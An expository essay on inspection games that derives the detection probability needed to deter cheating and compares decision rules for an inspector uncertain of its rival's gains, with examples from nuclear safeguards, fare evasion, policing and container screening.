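# Inspection games with an unknown rival: how likely must detection be to deter cheating?

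## What is an inspection game, and how likely must detection be to deter a known rival?

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party, the inspector, checks whether another party, the inspectee, keeps to an agreement or rule that it may gain from breaking. The rule might come from an arms control treaty, a tax code or the fare conditions of a tram network. The inspector has too few people and too little money to check everything, and the inspectee plans any violation with the inspections in mind. This planning distinguishes inspection games from ordinary quality control, where faults are not timed to avoid inspections. A State that hides nuclear material, for example, may well do so the day after an inspector's visit. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) makes the same distinction. It also excludes wartime search problems, such as a destroyer hunting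 a submarine, because a submarine that hides is breaking no agreement.

Researchers have applied these models to arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion, environmental pollution and homeland security, according to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014). To deter cheating in any of these fields, inspectors must inspect enough to make detection so likely that the other side prefers to comply. How likely that is depends on what the other side would gain by cheating. Inspectors seldom know this gain, but the case in which they do is the place to start because it yields a simple formula on which the harder cases build.

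### The payoffs and the threshold

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the simplest version for an arms control treaty. The inspectee either complies with the treaty or violates it, and the inspector either detects a violation or misses it. Each party has a payoff for each outcome, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that party.

| Outcome | Inspectee's payoff | Inspector's payoff |
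|---|---|---|
| The inspectee complies | 0 | 0 |
| The inspectee violates and the inspector detects it | −b | −a |
| The inspectee violates and the inspector misses it | d | −c |

The zeros make compliance the baseline against which the other numbers measure gains and losses. The inspectee receives the violation gain d if its violation goes undetected and loses the penalty b if the inspector detects it. Both d and b are positive. The inspector loses a from a detected violation and c from a missed one, with c > a > 0, so it prefers catching a violation to missing it but prefers compliance to either.

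Let p be the detection probability, the chance that the inspector detects a violation, if one occurs, in time to matter. An inspectee that violates loses b with probability p and gains d with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is therefore

−bp + d(1 − p) = d − p(b + d).

Complying pays 0. The inspectee does better by complying when d − p(b + d) is below zero, which is the same as

p > d/(b + d).

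Avenhaus states the same condition in terms of the chance that a violation escapes detection, which must stay below 1/(1 + d/b). The fraction d/(b + d) is the required detection probability, the lowest at which the inspectee does no better by violating. At exactly that probability, the inspectee is indifferent between violating and complying, but this boundary case does not matter in practice because, as Avenhaus and Krieger remark, any real estimate of the payoffs is uncertain.

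If a detected violation carries a penalty of 4, deterring an inspectee that would gain 1 from an undetected violation requires a detection probability of 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. At that level, a violation loses 4 one time in five and gains 1 four times in five, so its average payoff is zero. Deterring an inspectee that would gain 12 requires a probability of 12/(4 + 12), or 75%. If the inspector detected only 60% of violations, this second inspectee would still gain 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average from a violation, and would cheat.

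Only the ratio of gain to penalty matters, so multiplying both b and d by ten changes nothing. This helps an inspector who cannot put a number on either, but only a little. Avenhaus and Krieger, who find that the ratio is also enough for a whole family of more complicated games, warn that in many applications the payoffs "can be estimated only very roughly or not at all".

A larger penalty lowers the requirement:

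| Violation gain | Penalty 4 | Penalty 12 | Penalty 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 12 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 36 | 90% | 75% | 50% |

An inspector with detection probability p deters cheating for any gain up to b × p/(1 − p). With a penalty of 4, a detection probability of 50% deters gains up to 4, one of 90% deters gains up to 36, and one of 99% deters gains up to 396. The last few percentage points therefore matter mainly against a rival with very much to gain.

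### Where the penalty comes from, and when it fails

Inspectors usually control p but not b. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that States do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has no enforcement powers by its own account (IAEA 1983). After Israel bombed Iraq's Tamuz research reactor in June 1981, the IAEA's head of safeguards, Gruemm, wrote in *Safeguards and Tamuz* that early detection is only one component of deterrence, and that the main deterrent would be the sanctions a State expects from the UN Security Council. He asked whether those sanctions were anywhere near as effective as the inspections, but left the question open. He also quoted the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman, who thought the inspections reasonable but pointed out that a State can withdraw from the treaty at three months' notice. A State that withdraws lawfully in this way might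 face a smaller b than its inspectors suppose.

As b shrinks to zero, the required detection probability rises to 100%. If b is negative, the formula no longer applies, because the inspectee gains from violating even when it is caught. Suppose that it comes out ahead by 2 when caught, perhaps because a half-finished weapon is worth more to it than the sanctions cost, and by 12 when the inspector misses the violation. Its expected payoff from violating is then between 2 and 12 for every value of p, so it does better than complying even if detection is certain. No inspection rate deters such a party, and money spent raising p to deter it is wasted, although finding the violation may be valuable for other reasons.

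An inspectee at the other end has nothing to gain from cheating even if nobody looks. Its d is zero or negative, so it complies without inspection and the required detection probability is zero. Avenhaus excludes this case because it leaves the inspector nothing to do, but an inspector who does not know its rival cannot exclude the case so easily.

### What counts as p

The detection probability p is the inspection rate multiplied by the chance that a visit uncovers a violation. If the inspector visits a site with probability 80% and a visit uncovers a violation 90% of the time, p is 72%, just short of the 75% in the example above. If a visit uncovers a violation only 70% of the time, p cannot exceed 70% with one visit per site, however many inspectors there are.

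Deterrence also depends on the detection probability that the would-be violator faces, which can differ from the average. Avenhaus discusses a 1997 complaint by Munich's city treasurer that ticket inspectors on public transport were bringing in only about half of what they cost. By Avenhaus's account, the rate of checks was close to what the theory recommends, but the checks were not purely random. Habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them, and so ran a smaller risk than the average passenger.

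Finally, the calculation assumes that the inspectee knows p. An inspectee may cheat against its own interest if it underestimates p, or comply against its own interest if it overestimates p. Avenhaus and Krieger similarly assume that the inspected party knows the number of inspections. Sometimes the agreement fixes that number, and where it does not, a plant operator can watch the inspectors come and go or ask colleagues at other plants. Neither reason is conclusive, since an operator who knows the total for the whole country may still not know how many inspections his own plant will get. We nevertheless assume that the inspectee knows p until we discuss whether the inspector announces its plan.

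### Equilibrium, and why inspectors randomise

Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which neither party can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the inspectee gains d = 1 from an undetected violation and loses b = 4 from a detected one, and verification detects a violation 40% of the time. Then the pair "the inspector verifies, the inspectee complies" is a Nash equilibrium, because neither party gains by switching alone. If the inspectee violated, it would get 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 instead of 0. If the inspector stopped verifying, it would still get 0, because the inspectee would still be complying. The pair "the inspector does nothing, the inspectee complies" is not a Nash equilibrium, because the inspectee could gain 1 by violating.

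This equilibrium is a little fragile because the inspector gets 0 whether or not it verifies only if the cost of inspecting is left out of the payoffs, as it is in Avenhaus. With any cost, however small, an inspector confident of compliance would prefer not to inspect. The inspectee would then prefer to violate, the inspector would prefer to inspect again (if catching violators is worth the cost), and the cycle would repeat. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) starts from this cycle, which rules out any equilibrium in which each side picks one action.

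The only equilibrium left is in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing at random among actions with fixed probabilities, such as checking each passenger with probability 5%. Avenhaus applies the idea to the Munich trams. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the fare is 3 euros, the fine is 60 euros, and a check costs the company 1.20 euros per passenger. A passenger who dodges the fare loses 60 euros if checked, so dodging and paying have the same expected cost when the chance of a check is 3/60, or 5%. The company breaks even on a check when the share of dodgers times 60 equals 1.20, so when 2% of passengers dodge. In equilibrium, the company checks 5% of passengers and 2% of passengers dodge the fare.

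The 5% comes from the same formula as before. Compared with paying, an undetected dodger gains 3 and a detected one loses 57, and 3/(57 + 3) is 5%. The 2% is new and, oddly, does not depend on the fare. Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs, as *Finite Population Dynamics* also stresses. In that paper's version of the game, the inspector does not collect the penalty, and a heavier penalty leads to fewer inspections but leaves the violation rate unchanged. This result assumes that the inspector weighs the cost of each check and is free to change its mind. It need not hold for an inspector who can commit to a plan in advance.

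### A rival whose payoffs are unknown

So far both parties know b and d. A game has incomplete information when some player does not fully know the rules, in particular another player's payoffs. The *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel economics prize gives the example of a government that wants to deregulate a firm without knowing the firm's costs, which the managers know.

The economist John Harsanyi, who shared that prize, worked out how to analyse such games. The difficulty was that my best move depends on what I think your payoffs are, on what I think you think mine are, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, replaced this endless series of guesses with a lottery. Each player has several possible versions, which Harsanyi called types, and a random draw at the start of the game settles which type each player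 is. Everyone knows the odds, but each player sees only his own result. The players are then in much the same position as card players who know the deck but not each other's hands, and the usual methods of game theory apply.

A type is one possible version of the inspectee, with its own payoffs. For example, one type might gain 1 from an undetected violation and another might gain 12, while both would lose 4 if caught. The inspector's prior belief is the probability it gives each type before inspecting, say 90% for the type that gains 1 and 10% for the type that gains 12. In Harsanyi's version of the game, a lottery with those odds picks the inspectee's type. The inspectee sees the result, so it knows whether a 20% or a 75% chance of detection would be enough to deter it, but the inspector knows only the odds.

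The main version of Harsanyi's theory assumes that the odds are common knowledge, so the inspectee knows how likely the inspector thinks it is to be the dangerous type. This might nearly hold for two firms in the same market, but it is less plausible for two rival governments. Harsanyi was aware of the problem and extended the theory to players whose beliefs are inconsistent with each other, but most applications use the simpler version.

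### From test bans to safeguards

Harsanyi had a practical reason to think about governments that do not know each other's payoffs. From 1966 to 1968, he and other prominent game theorists advised the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency through Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton, according to the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*. The agency had commissioned some of the first serious studies of inspection games from Mathematica a few years earlier.

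Those early studies were mostly about nuclear tests. On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union declared that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same while the three negotiated a treaty (CNA, *Working with the Adversary*, 2023). The US-Soviet moratorium lasted until 1961. A permanent ban would have needed some way of telling underground explosions from earthquakes, and inspectors could not visit the site of every tremor. Dresher (1962) modelled this problem as a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The inspector may examine only a fixed number of events and has to decide which ones. These could be seismic events under a test ban, or items from an assembly line under a limit on arms production. Avenhaus and Krieger think Dresher's game is probably the first genuine inspection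 game in the open literature.

In Dresher's game the inspectee can count the inspector's visits, which makes deterrence harder than the basic formula implies. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, an inspection always finds a violation committed in the same period, and b and d are both 1, so the required detection probability is 50%. If the inspectee cannot see the visit, the inspector can choose the period by coin toss and reach 50% in each. An inspectee that can see the visit can comply in the first period and cheat in the second only if the inspection has already been used. Against a coin toss, this plan gains 1 with probability one half and never risks detection. The inspector does best by inspecting in the first period with probability one third, but this still leaves the inspectee with an expected gain of one third.

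In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) divide the later history by treaty. From about 1961 to 1968, most studies concerned a test ban. They used much game theory but paid little attention to measurement errors. From 1968 to about 1985, the main stimulus for research was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of checks, on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Before the nuclear age, international agreements had rested "chiefly on the good faith of the parties", in the IAEA's words. Systematic checks began only in the 1950s, when States started to export nuclear materials and equipment.

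Safeguards also brought statistics into the models, because inspectors compare a plant's books with the material actually there and have to judge whether a difference reflects measurement error or a diversion. With statistics came the possibility of a false alarm, a finding of violation against an inspectee that complied. After 1985, new treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons raised further problems, as did what many saw as failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea. Work since the mid-1990s has paid more attention to the timing of inspections within the year, which is the subject of Avenhaus and Krieger's book. The models also spread to other fields, including accounting and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

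### The charge of bad faith

According to Avenhaus, arms control officials and many political scientists frequently complain that the analysts who build these models always assume a State might cheat, even after it has ratified the agreement. A government that joins a treaty voluntarily and opens its plants to foreign inspectors may reasonably resent being modeled as a player with a payoff for violation.

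Avenhaus replies that the method requires assuming a violation, because to show that compliance is an equilibrium, one has to calculate what the State would get by departing from it. Without that calculation, one cannot show that inspections deter anything. Avenhaus and Krieger later call an inspection system effective if compliance is the inspected party's equilibrium strategy, and efficient if it achieves this at the lowest cost. Establishing either requires calculating the payoff from a violation, even for a State that will never commit one. Gruemm drew a comparison with airport guards, who have to treat every passenger as a possible carrier of weapons and cannot exempt well-dressed gentlemen.

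This seems right. Including a violation in the model does not predict that it will happen, and in the basic game it does not happen if p is high enough. But the complaint is still partly justified, because the analyst must also choose a value for d, and choosing a large one for a particular State is a claim about that State's interests. The equilibrium argument does not show that this claim is true. If the State has nothing to gain from cheating, its required detection probability is zero, and inspections add nothing to deterrence.

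The IAEA has traditionally dealt with this awkwardness by treating all States alike. Carlson, of the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, says the scope and intensity of its safeguards rest on the hypothesis that the risk of diversion is the same in every State, low but not zero. In effect, the IAEA holds the same prior belief about every State, which is diplomatic but fits poorly with the formula. Avenhaus and Krieger observe that basing the inspection effort on known gains and losses amounts to choosing a detection probability when there is only one State, but not when there are several with different incentives, because no single probability is right for all of them. When IAEA administrators tried to find one anyway, the American statistician Carl Bennett remarked: "They are looking for a technical solution of a political problem."

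## How do beliefs about the rival's gains change the detection probability needed?

An inspector who does not know how much its rival would gain from cheating must still choose one detection probability. That probability will be too low to deter some possible rivals and higher than necessary for others, so the choice depends on how likely the inspector thinks each gain is.

### The cutoff

Write F(x) for the probability, in the inspector's prior belief, that the violation gain d is x or less. Suppose for now that every type would lose the same penalty b, and that the inspector knows b. As in the basic game, a detection probability of p deters gains up to bp/(1 − p). Every type with a gain above this cutoff violates, so the chance of a violation is

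1 − F(bp/(1 − p)).

An inspector who wants this chance to be at most 5% has to set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of the distribution, the value that the rival's gain has no more than a 5% chance of exceeding. If that percentile is q, the inspector needs a detection probability p of q/(b + q). A stricter tolerance means a higher percentile and so a higher p. The middle of the distribution doesn't affect the calculation.

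*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) models policing in the same way. The police cannot see how much a citizen would gain from a crime, but they know the distribution F of gains across the population. A citizen with benefit x who faces a penalty T commits the crime if x is greater than pT, so the share of offenders is 1 − F(pT). The cutoff is pT instead of bp/(1 − p) because these offenders keep the benefit even when caught, just as a driver who gets a speeding ticket has still saved time.

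The difference matters when gains are large. With a penalty of 4, an offender who keeps a gain of 1 even when caught complies only if p is at least 25%, compared with 20% if getting caught forfeits the gain. If the offender keeps a gain of 12, even certain detection is not a deterrent. An arms inspector who finds violations too late to undo them faces this harder problem. The two formulas agree if b is the net loss from getting caught, T − x, as in the tram example, where a 60-euro fine cost the fare dodger only 57 euros more than paying the fare.

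b can also vary by type, so the inspector needs a distribution for the ratio r = d/b. The required detection probability is r/(1 + r). A government with a modest gain but little fear of sanctions can be harder to deter than one with a large gain and a lot of foreign trade to lose.

### Why the average gain misleads

Suppose that the penalty is 4 and the inspector thinks three types possible. The figures are invented for illustration.

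| Type | Violation gain | Probability | Required detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-gain | −1 | 70% | 0% |
| Low-gain | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| High-gain | 12 | 10% | 75% |

The mean gain is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 0.7. An inspector who put this into the formula would choose a detection probability of 0.7/4.7, or about 15%. At that probability, both the low-gain and high-gain types violate, so the chance of a violation is 30%, the same as with no inspections.

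The mean fails because no inspectee has the mean gain. Each type compares its own gain with the risk, but averaging lets the peaceful type's loss offset the dangerous type's gain. If the no-gain type would lose 3 from a violation instead of 1, the mean gain would fall to −0.7 and no inspection would be needed under the formula, although neither of the types that need deterring has changed.

The method still fails if the inspector leaves out the no-gain type. The mean gain of the other two types is about 4.7, which gives a detection probability of 54%. This is far more than the low-gain type requires and far less than the high-gain type requires, so 34 percentage points of it deter nobody. Averaging the required detection probabilities instead of the gains gives 11.5%, which is even worse.

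Under the quantile rule, an inspector who tolerates a 10% chance of violation must deter gains up to 1 and chooses a detection probability of 20%. One who tolerates only a 5% chance must deter gains up to 12 and chooses 75%.

When the rival's gain can take any value in a continuous range, the detection probability needed depends on how quickly large gains become improbable. For example, suppose the mean gain is 4 and the penalty is again 4. Under an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the chance that the gain exceeds x is e^(−x/4). Under a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail, it is (2/x)² for any x above 2. A detection probability of 50% is enough to deter a rival whose gain equals the mean, but it leaves a 37% chance of violation under the exponential distribution and 25% under the Pareto.

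| Tolerated chance of violation | Detection probability needed, thin tail | Detection probability needed, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 61% |
| 5% | 75% | 69% |
| 1% | 82% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 87% | 94% |

At a tolerance of 10%, the heavy-tailed distribution requires a lower detection probability than the lighter-tailed one, because more of its probability lies at small gains. At 0.1%, it requires the inspector to detect at least 94% of violations, compared with 87% for the lighter-tailed one. An inspector with a strict tolerance therefore needs to know the shape of the tail, the part of the distribution it has the least evidence about.

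### What the inspector stands to lose

To decide how much risk to tolerate, which the quantile rule leaves open, the inspector has to compare the harm from a violation with the cost of inspecting. Bier and Haphuriwat (2011), in *Analytical method to identify the number of containers to inspect*, take this approach to screening freight at US ports. They look for the proportion of containers to inspect that minimises the defender's expected loss, given that attackers respond to it.

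In the three-type example, suppose that the inspector loses 100 from a missed violation and 20 from a detected one, and that inspections cost 20p, so that certain detection would cost 20. If V is the chance of a violation at detection probability p, the expected loss is

20p + V × (100 − 80p).

| Detection probability | Chance of violation | Chance of undetected violation | Inspection cost | Total expected loss |
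|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30 |
| 15% | 30% | 25.5% | 3 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 10% | 8% | 4 | 12.4 |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 10 | 16 |
| 74% | 10% | 2.6% | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 15 | 15 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 20 | 20 |

The best detection probability is 20%, which deters the low-gain type but not the high-gain type. Deterring the high-gain type as well would add 11 to the cost of inspection and save only 8.4.

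The 15% detection probability derived from the mean gain is nearly the worst choice in the table. It costs 3, and the only benefit is that the inspector sometimes catches a violator it could have deterred by spending 1 more. Between 20% and 75%, each extra percentage point costs 0.20 and saves 0.08 by catching the high-gain type more often, so the loss gradually rises. When p reaches 75%, the high-gain type is deterred and the loss drops from about 19 to 15.

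Detection can be worthwhile even when it deters no one, if violations are likely enough. In this example, V must be above 25%, since the inspector saves 80 every time it catches a violation it would otherwise have missed. When the detection probability is below 20%, V is 30%, so an extra percentage point of detection costs 0.20 and saves 0.24. This gain is trivial compared with the drop at 20%. An inspector that expects to deter somebody should therefore look first at the thresholds of the types it thinks possible, and be wary of detection probabilities between them.

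### Why a small change of belief can move the target so far

The best target depends on h, the probability of the high-gain type. If the low-gain type's probability stays at 20% and the no-gain type makes up the rest, the expected loss at p = 20% is 4 + 84h, because a violation by the high-gain type causes an average loss of 84. At p = 75% the expected loss is 15 whatever h is, because nobody violates. The two losses are equal when h = 11/84, or about 13%. The best target is p = 20% when h is below that value and p = 75% when h is above it.

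An inspector who revises h from 12% to 15%, perhaps after one worrying intelligence report, should therefore raise its detection probability from 20% to 75%. The increase is this large because no target in between is useful. A target of 40%, for example, would cost 8 and deter exactly the same types as 20%. The expected losses of the two good options change smoothly with h, but the best target jumps by 55 percentage points when the higher option's expected loss falls below the lower option's.

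The break-even probability is the extra cost of inspection divided by the loss that the extra inspection prevents. It moves with the stakes:

- If a missed violation costs 1,000 instead of 100, the target jumps to 75% once h passes 1.4%.
- If inspections cost twice as much, it jumps only at 26%.

If a violation would be catastrophic, even a very small chance that the rival has a lot to gain from cheating can determine the detection probability needed. Two analysts who agree that such a rival is unlikely may still disagree completely about how much to inspect.

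A disagreement near the break-even point does little harm. At h = 12%, the 20% target has an expected loss of 14.1 and the 75% target a loss of 15. At h = 15%, the figures are 16.6 and 15. Picking the wrong target adds at most 1.6 to the inspector's expected loss, so the inspector should not put much effort into finding out whether 12% or 15% is the better estimate. The harm is much greater when h is far from the break-even point and the inspector does not know it. If h is actually 30%, the 20% target has an expected loss of 29.2, almost twice that of the 75% target.

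The jump also depends on there being no possible gains between 1 and 12. If gains were spread evenly enough, each increase in p would deter a few more types, and the target could move gradually. But gaps are plausible where the types represent different political situations, such as a government that wants a little flexibility and one that has decided it needs a bomb.

An inspector with many inspectees can also treat them differently even though they look equally likely to cheat. Eeckhout and colleagues illustrate this with 100 citizens, half of whom never commit crimes, while the other half do so unless they are certain that the police will catch them. Fifty citizens have brown eyes and 50 have blue eyes, and eye color is unrelated to criminality. The police can check 50 people. If they check at random, everyone faces a 50% risk, which deters nobody, and the crime rate is 50%. If they instead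 announce that they will check every brown-eyed citizen and no blue-eyed one, all the brown-eyed citizens obey the law and the crime rate falls to 25%.

Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two such groups. The same method works in the three-type example. Suppose the inspector can achieve an average detection probability of 40% across many inspectees. If all of them face 40%, each has a 10% chance of violating. If 36% of them face 75% and the rest face 20%, the average detection probability is still about 40%, but the average chance of violation falls to 6.4%.

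This only works if the inspectees know which group they are in and cannot switch. Belgian police came close to this in Eastern Flanders, where they announced in advance where and when they would run radar controls on highways. Eeckhout and colleagues used the difference in speeding between announced and unannounced controls to estimate how much speeding extra enforcement would deter, and concluded that the value of the lives saved would about equal the cost. A State that knows this is its year of heavy inspection can wait until the next year to cheat, whereas a driver cannot easily move a journey to another highway. Treaty members might also object to much more intrusive checks on a third of them, although choosing that third by lot would avoid implying that any of them was suspected of cheating.

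### Deterrence and assurance

At a detection probability of 20%, the inspectee has a 10% chance of violating. The inspector misses four in five violations, so the chance of an undetected violation is 8%.

By the standard of deterrence, the inspector has succeeded with one of the two types that wanted to violate. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) describes deterrence as the aim that people generally regard as primary in any verification regime. The standard of assurance instead requires the probability of an undetected violation to be low, for whatever reason.

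Assurance, unlike deterrence, depends on how likely each type is. Deterring the high-gain type takes a 75% detection probability whether the chance of facing it is 10% or 0.1%. But if the chance is 0.1%, the probability of an undetected violation at p = 20% is just 0.08%, so the inspector can be confident of compliance even though it can't deter the only type that would cheat. Most countries have this kind of assurance about most of their neighbors without inspecting them.

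Raising the detection probability from 20% to 50% in the example deters nobody, but it reduces the chance of an undetected violation from 8% to 5%. Whether this is worth 6 units of inspection depends on what the inspector can do after detecting a violation, and in the example it is not. Each extra percentage point of detection saves 0.08. If detection led to a complete remedy, so that a detected violation caused no loss, each point would save 0.10, which is still only half of its inspection cost.

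The standards also differ in what happens when the inspector misjudges the gains. If the high-gain type would actually gain 13 rather than 12, deterring it requires a detection probability of 76.5%, so an inspector at exactly 75% fails to deter it. The chance of violation rises from zero to 10%, but the chance of an undetected violation rises only to 2.5%, because the inspector still catches three violations in four. If the inspector has instead chosen 20% and the low-gain type would actually gain 1.1, deterrence fails for this type too, and the chance of an undetected violation triples from 8% to 24%. A low target that relies entirely on deterrence therefore gives little protection if the inspector slightly underestimates the gain, because most violations go undetected.

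### When the prior is unreliable

The discussion so far has assumed that the inspector knows F. Eeckhout and colleagues assume the same of the police, who could at least learn it from experience, since the data in their study cover 6.5 million cars. Nobody has a comparable record of governments deciding whether to break a treaty, so the 10% for the high-gain type may be little better than a guess.

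The inspector can ignore the probabilities and prepare for the worst case, setting p for the type with the largest gain among those it cannot rule out. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) develops this approach for games in which one player moves first and knows the other's payoffs only to within an interval. Even in complicated games, the approach requires not much more computation than when the payoffs are known. The basic inspection game requires almost none. If the gain is between −1 and 12, the inspector sets p for a gain of 12, which gives 75%.

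This rule needs no prior, so nobody can persuade the inspector to lower the target by arguing that the rival is probably friendly. But the least plausible type on the list determines the target. Adding a type that gains 396 raises the target to 99%, however improbable that type is, and there is no obvious place to stop adding types.

*Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (Haphuriwat et al., 2011) concludes that deterring terrorists would probably require inspecting 100% of containers unless the defender threatens severe retaliation. *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) shows why with a version of the same model. Without retaliation, a smuggler with one bomb loses only a, the cost of acquiring and smuggling it, if the attempt fails. If success is worth v before subtracting this cost, the required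 detection probability is 1 − a/v, which is the familiar formula with b = a and d = v − a. If v is 100 times a, the required probability is 99%, so inspecting every container is not enough if each inspection catches a hidden bomb only 90% of the time.

Worst-case reasoning also works poorly when several parties share the defense. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) points out that no single case is then the worst for all of them. Treaty members may be in this position, since one may fear a secret enrichment plant next door while another worries more about chemical weapons.

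A less extreme approach is to minimise the greatest possible regret. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes regret as the difference between what a defender's strategy achieves and what the best strategy would have achieved if the defender had known the attacker's payoffs. In *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography*, Kouam, Rass and colleagues (2026) use this method for an organisation that must choose encryption without knowing whether the attacker has a criminal gang's budget or a state's.

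In the three-type example, regret and the worst case both point to 75%, because inspection is cheap compared with a missed violation. They come apart if inspection is expensive. Suppose that it costs 100p instead of 20p:

| Detection probability | Loss against no-gain type | Loss against low-gain type | Loss against high-gain type | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
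| 20% | 20 | 20 | 104 | 29 |
| 75% | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Under the worst-case rule, the inspector still chooses 75%, since a certain loss of 75 is better than a possible loss of 100 or 104. But if the rival has nothing to gain, the inspector loses 75 unnecessarily and has a regret of 75. Choosing 20% limits the regret to 29, the difference between losing 104 to the high-gain type and losing 75 to deter it. This seems more reasonable, although minimizing the maximum regret, like the worst-case rule, ignores probabilities and so depends on which types are on the list.

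The quantile rule is a compromise that uses only a little of the prior. The inspector only has to answer a question such as "what gain are we 95% sure that this rival does not exceed?" Experts can usefully debate this, and adding a bizarre type with a probability of one in a million does not change the answer. But the rule ignores how bad things are beyond the quantile, and a dispute over one percentage point can also change the target greatly. In the example, lowering the tolerance from 10% to 9% raises the target from 20% to 75%.

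Alternatively, the inspector can choose a target by any of these methods and add a safety margin. The case for a margin is that errors are lopsided. In the example, going 5 points above 75% costs 1 extra, while falling one point short raises the expected loss by almost 4. The case against is that the size of the margin is arbitrary, and an inspector that adds 5 points everywhere gets very uneven protection:

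| Target | Largest gain deterred | Target plus 5 points | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 75% | 12 | 80% | 16 |
| 90% | 36 | 95% | 76 |

It makes more sense to apply the margin to the gain and the penalty and then calculate p. If an inspector allows for a gain twice the estimate and a penalty half the estimate, a required p of 20% rises to 50%, and one of 75% rises to 92%.

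The penalty needs a separate safety margin because threats are not always credible. Shan and Zhuang let the defender decide after a smuggling attempt whether to carry out its threatened retaliation. They find that the defender may make an empty threat if retaliating is expensive or if breaking its word does little damage to its reputation, and that deterrence then requires more inspection. Suppose the rival in the three-type example expects a 50% chance of facing the penalty of 4 if caught, and would otherwise lose nothing by getting caught. Its expected penalty is then 2, which raises the required detection probability to 33% for the low-gain type and 86% for the high-gain type, so both of the original targets are too low.

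The example assumes that the cost of inspection rises in proportion to p, which is optimistic near 100%. Suppose instead that each visit independently has a 50% chance of finding a violation if there is one. Two visits then give a detection probability of 75%, three give 87.5% and seven give just over 99%. With a penalty of 4, these deter gains of up to 12, 28 and 508. Each extra visit slightly more than doubles the gain that the inspector can deter, so a few more visits are enough to cover even a large error in the estimated gain. This only holds if the visits are independent. If the inspectee has hidden the violation at a site that the inspector does not know about, more visits to the declared site will not find it.

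Other methods lie between the average and the worst case. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) studies leaders and followers who give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. In the main example, the formula for a loss L is (1/θ) × log E[exp(θL)], where E is the average over the possible outcomes and θ controls the extra weight. The result approaches the expected loss as θ goes to zero and the worst case as θ grows.

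Sinha applies the formula to randomness that remains even when both players know the game, but an inspector can also use it for a doubtful prior. With the original inspection cost of 20p and θ = 0.01, the 20% target scores 16.4 and the 75% target scores 15. The inspector now prefers 75%, even though it still gives the high-gain type a probability of only 10%, because the formula's weights treat that type as about twice as likely. But officials may find it even harder to choose θ than to say what gain they are 95% sure of.

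All of these methods require judgment about which types are possible. For an inspector with a rough but informative prior, a high quantile with a margin on both d and b seems the most practical choice, since it is at least clear what evidence would change the target. Planning for the worst case makes more sense where a single violation would be ruinous and extra detection is cheap.

### Unknown resources instead of unknown motives

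Some inspection games with incomplete information do not model deterrence. In McCann and Dahan's (2025) *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, an inspector does not know what a smuggler has to hide. Smuggler types differ in the number and value of their illegal goods, but every type ships all it has and chooses only where to hide it. The inspector tries to maximise the value of the goods it finds, and the smuggler tries to minimise that value.

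Because the inspector here cares about the total value it intercepts, the average value of the goods across types does matter, and McCann and Dahan use it to decide where the best inspection teams should go. There is no threshold at which the smuggler stops, so there is no required detection probability.

Their application to drug smuggling suggests that this is sometimes the right model. They assume that a team can inspect at most 3.8% of the containers at a port each week. Even the most accurate team, with German shepherds, finds drugs in 86.8% of cases, so p is only about 3.3%. By the deterrence formula, this would deter only smugglers whose gain is below about 3.4% of the penalty. An inspector in this position may as well assume that smuggling will happen and focus on finding as much as possible.

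McCann and Dahan also find that the smuggler's equilibrium strategy does not depend on the quality of the inspector's equipment, so the inspector gains nothing by concealing that quality. This result does not apply to deterrence, where the inspectee's decision to violate depends directly on p.

McCann and Dahan modeled a cartel whose weekly shipments follow one of six profiles, based on estimated US drug imports from 2017 to 2022. They compared an agency that knows the profile with one that considers all six equally likely. Knowing the profile raised the value of seized drugs by an average of $20.04 million a year in California and $7.38 million in Florida. In California, the first reductions in uncertainty had almost no effect and later ones had much more, so a small amount of intelligence may not help much.

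In the three-type deterrence example, an inspector who knew the rival's type in advance would set the detection probability at 0%, 20% or 75%, depending on the type. This would reduce its expected loss from 12.4 to 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.3. Of the 10.1 saved, 7.3 comes from deterring the high-gain type and 2.8 from not inspecting a rival that never meant to cheat.

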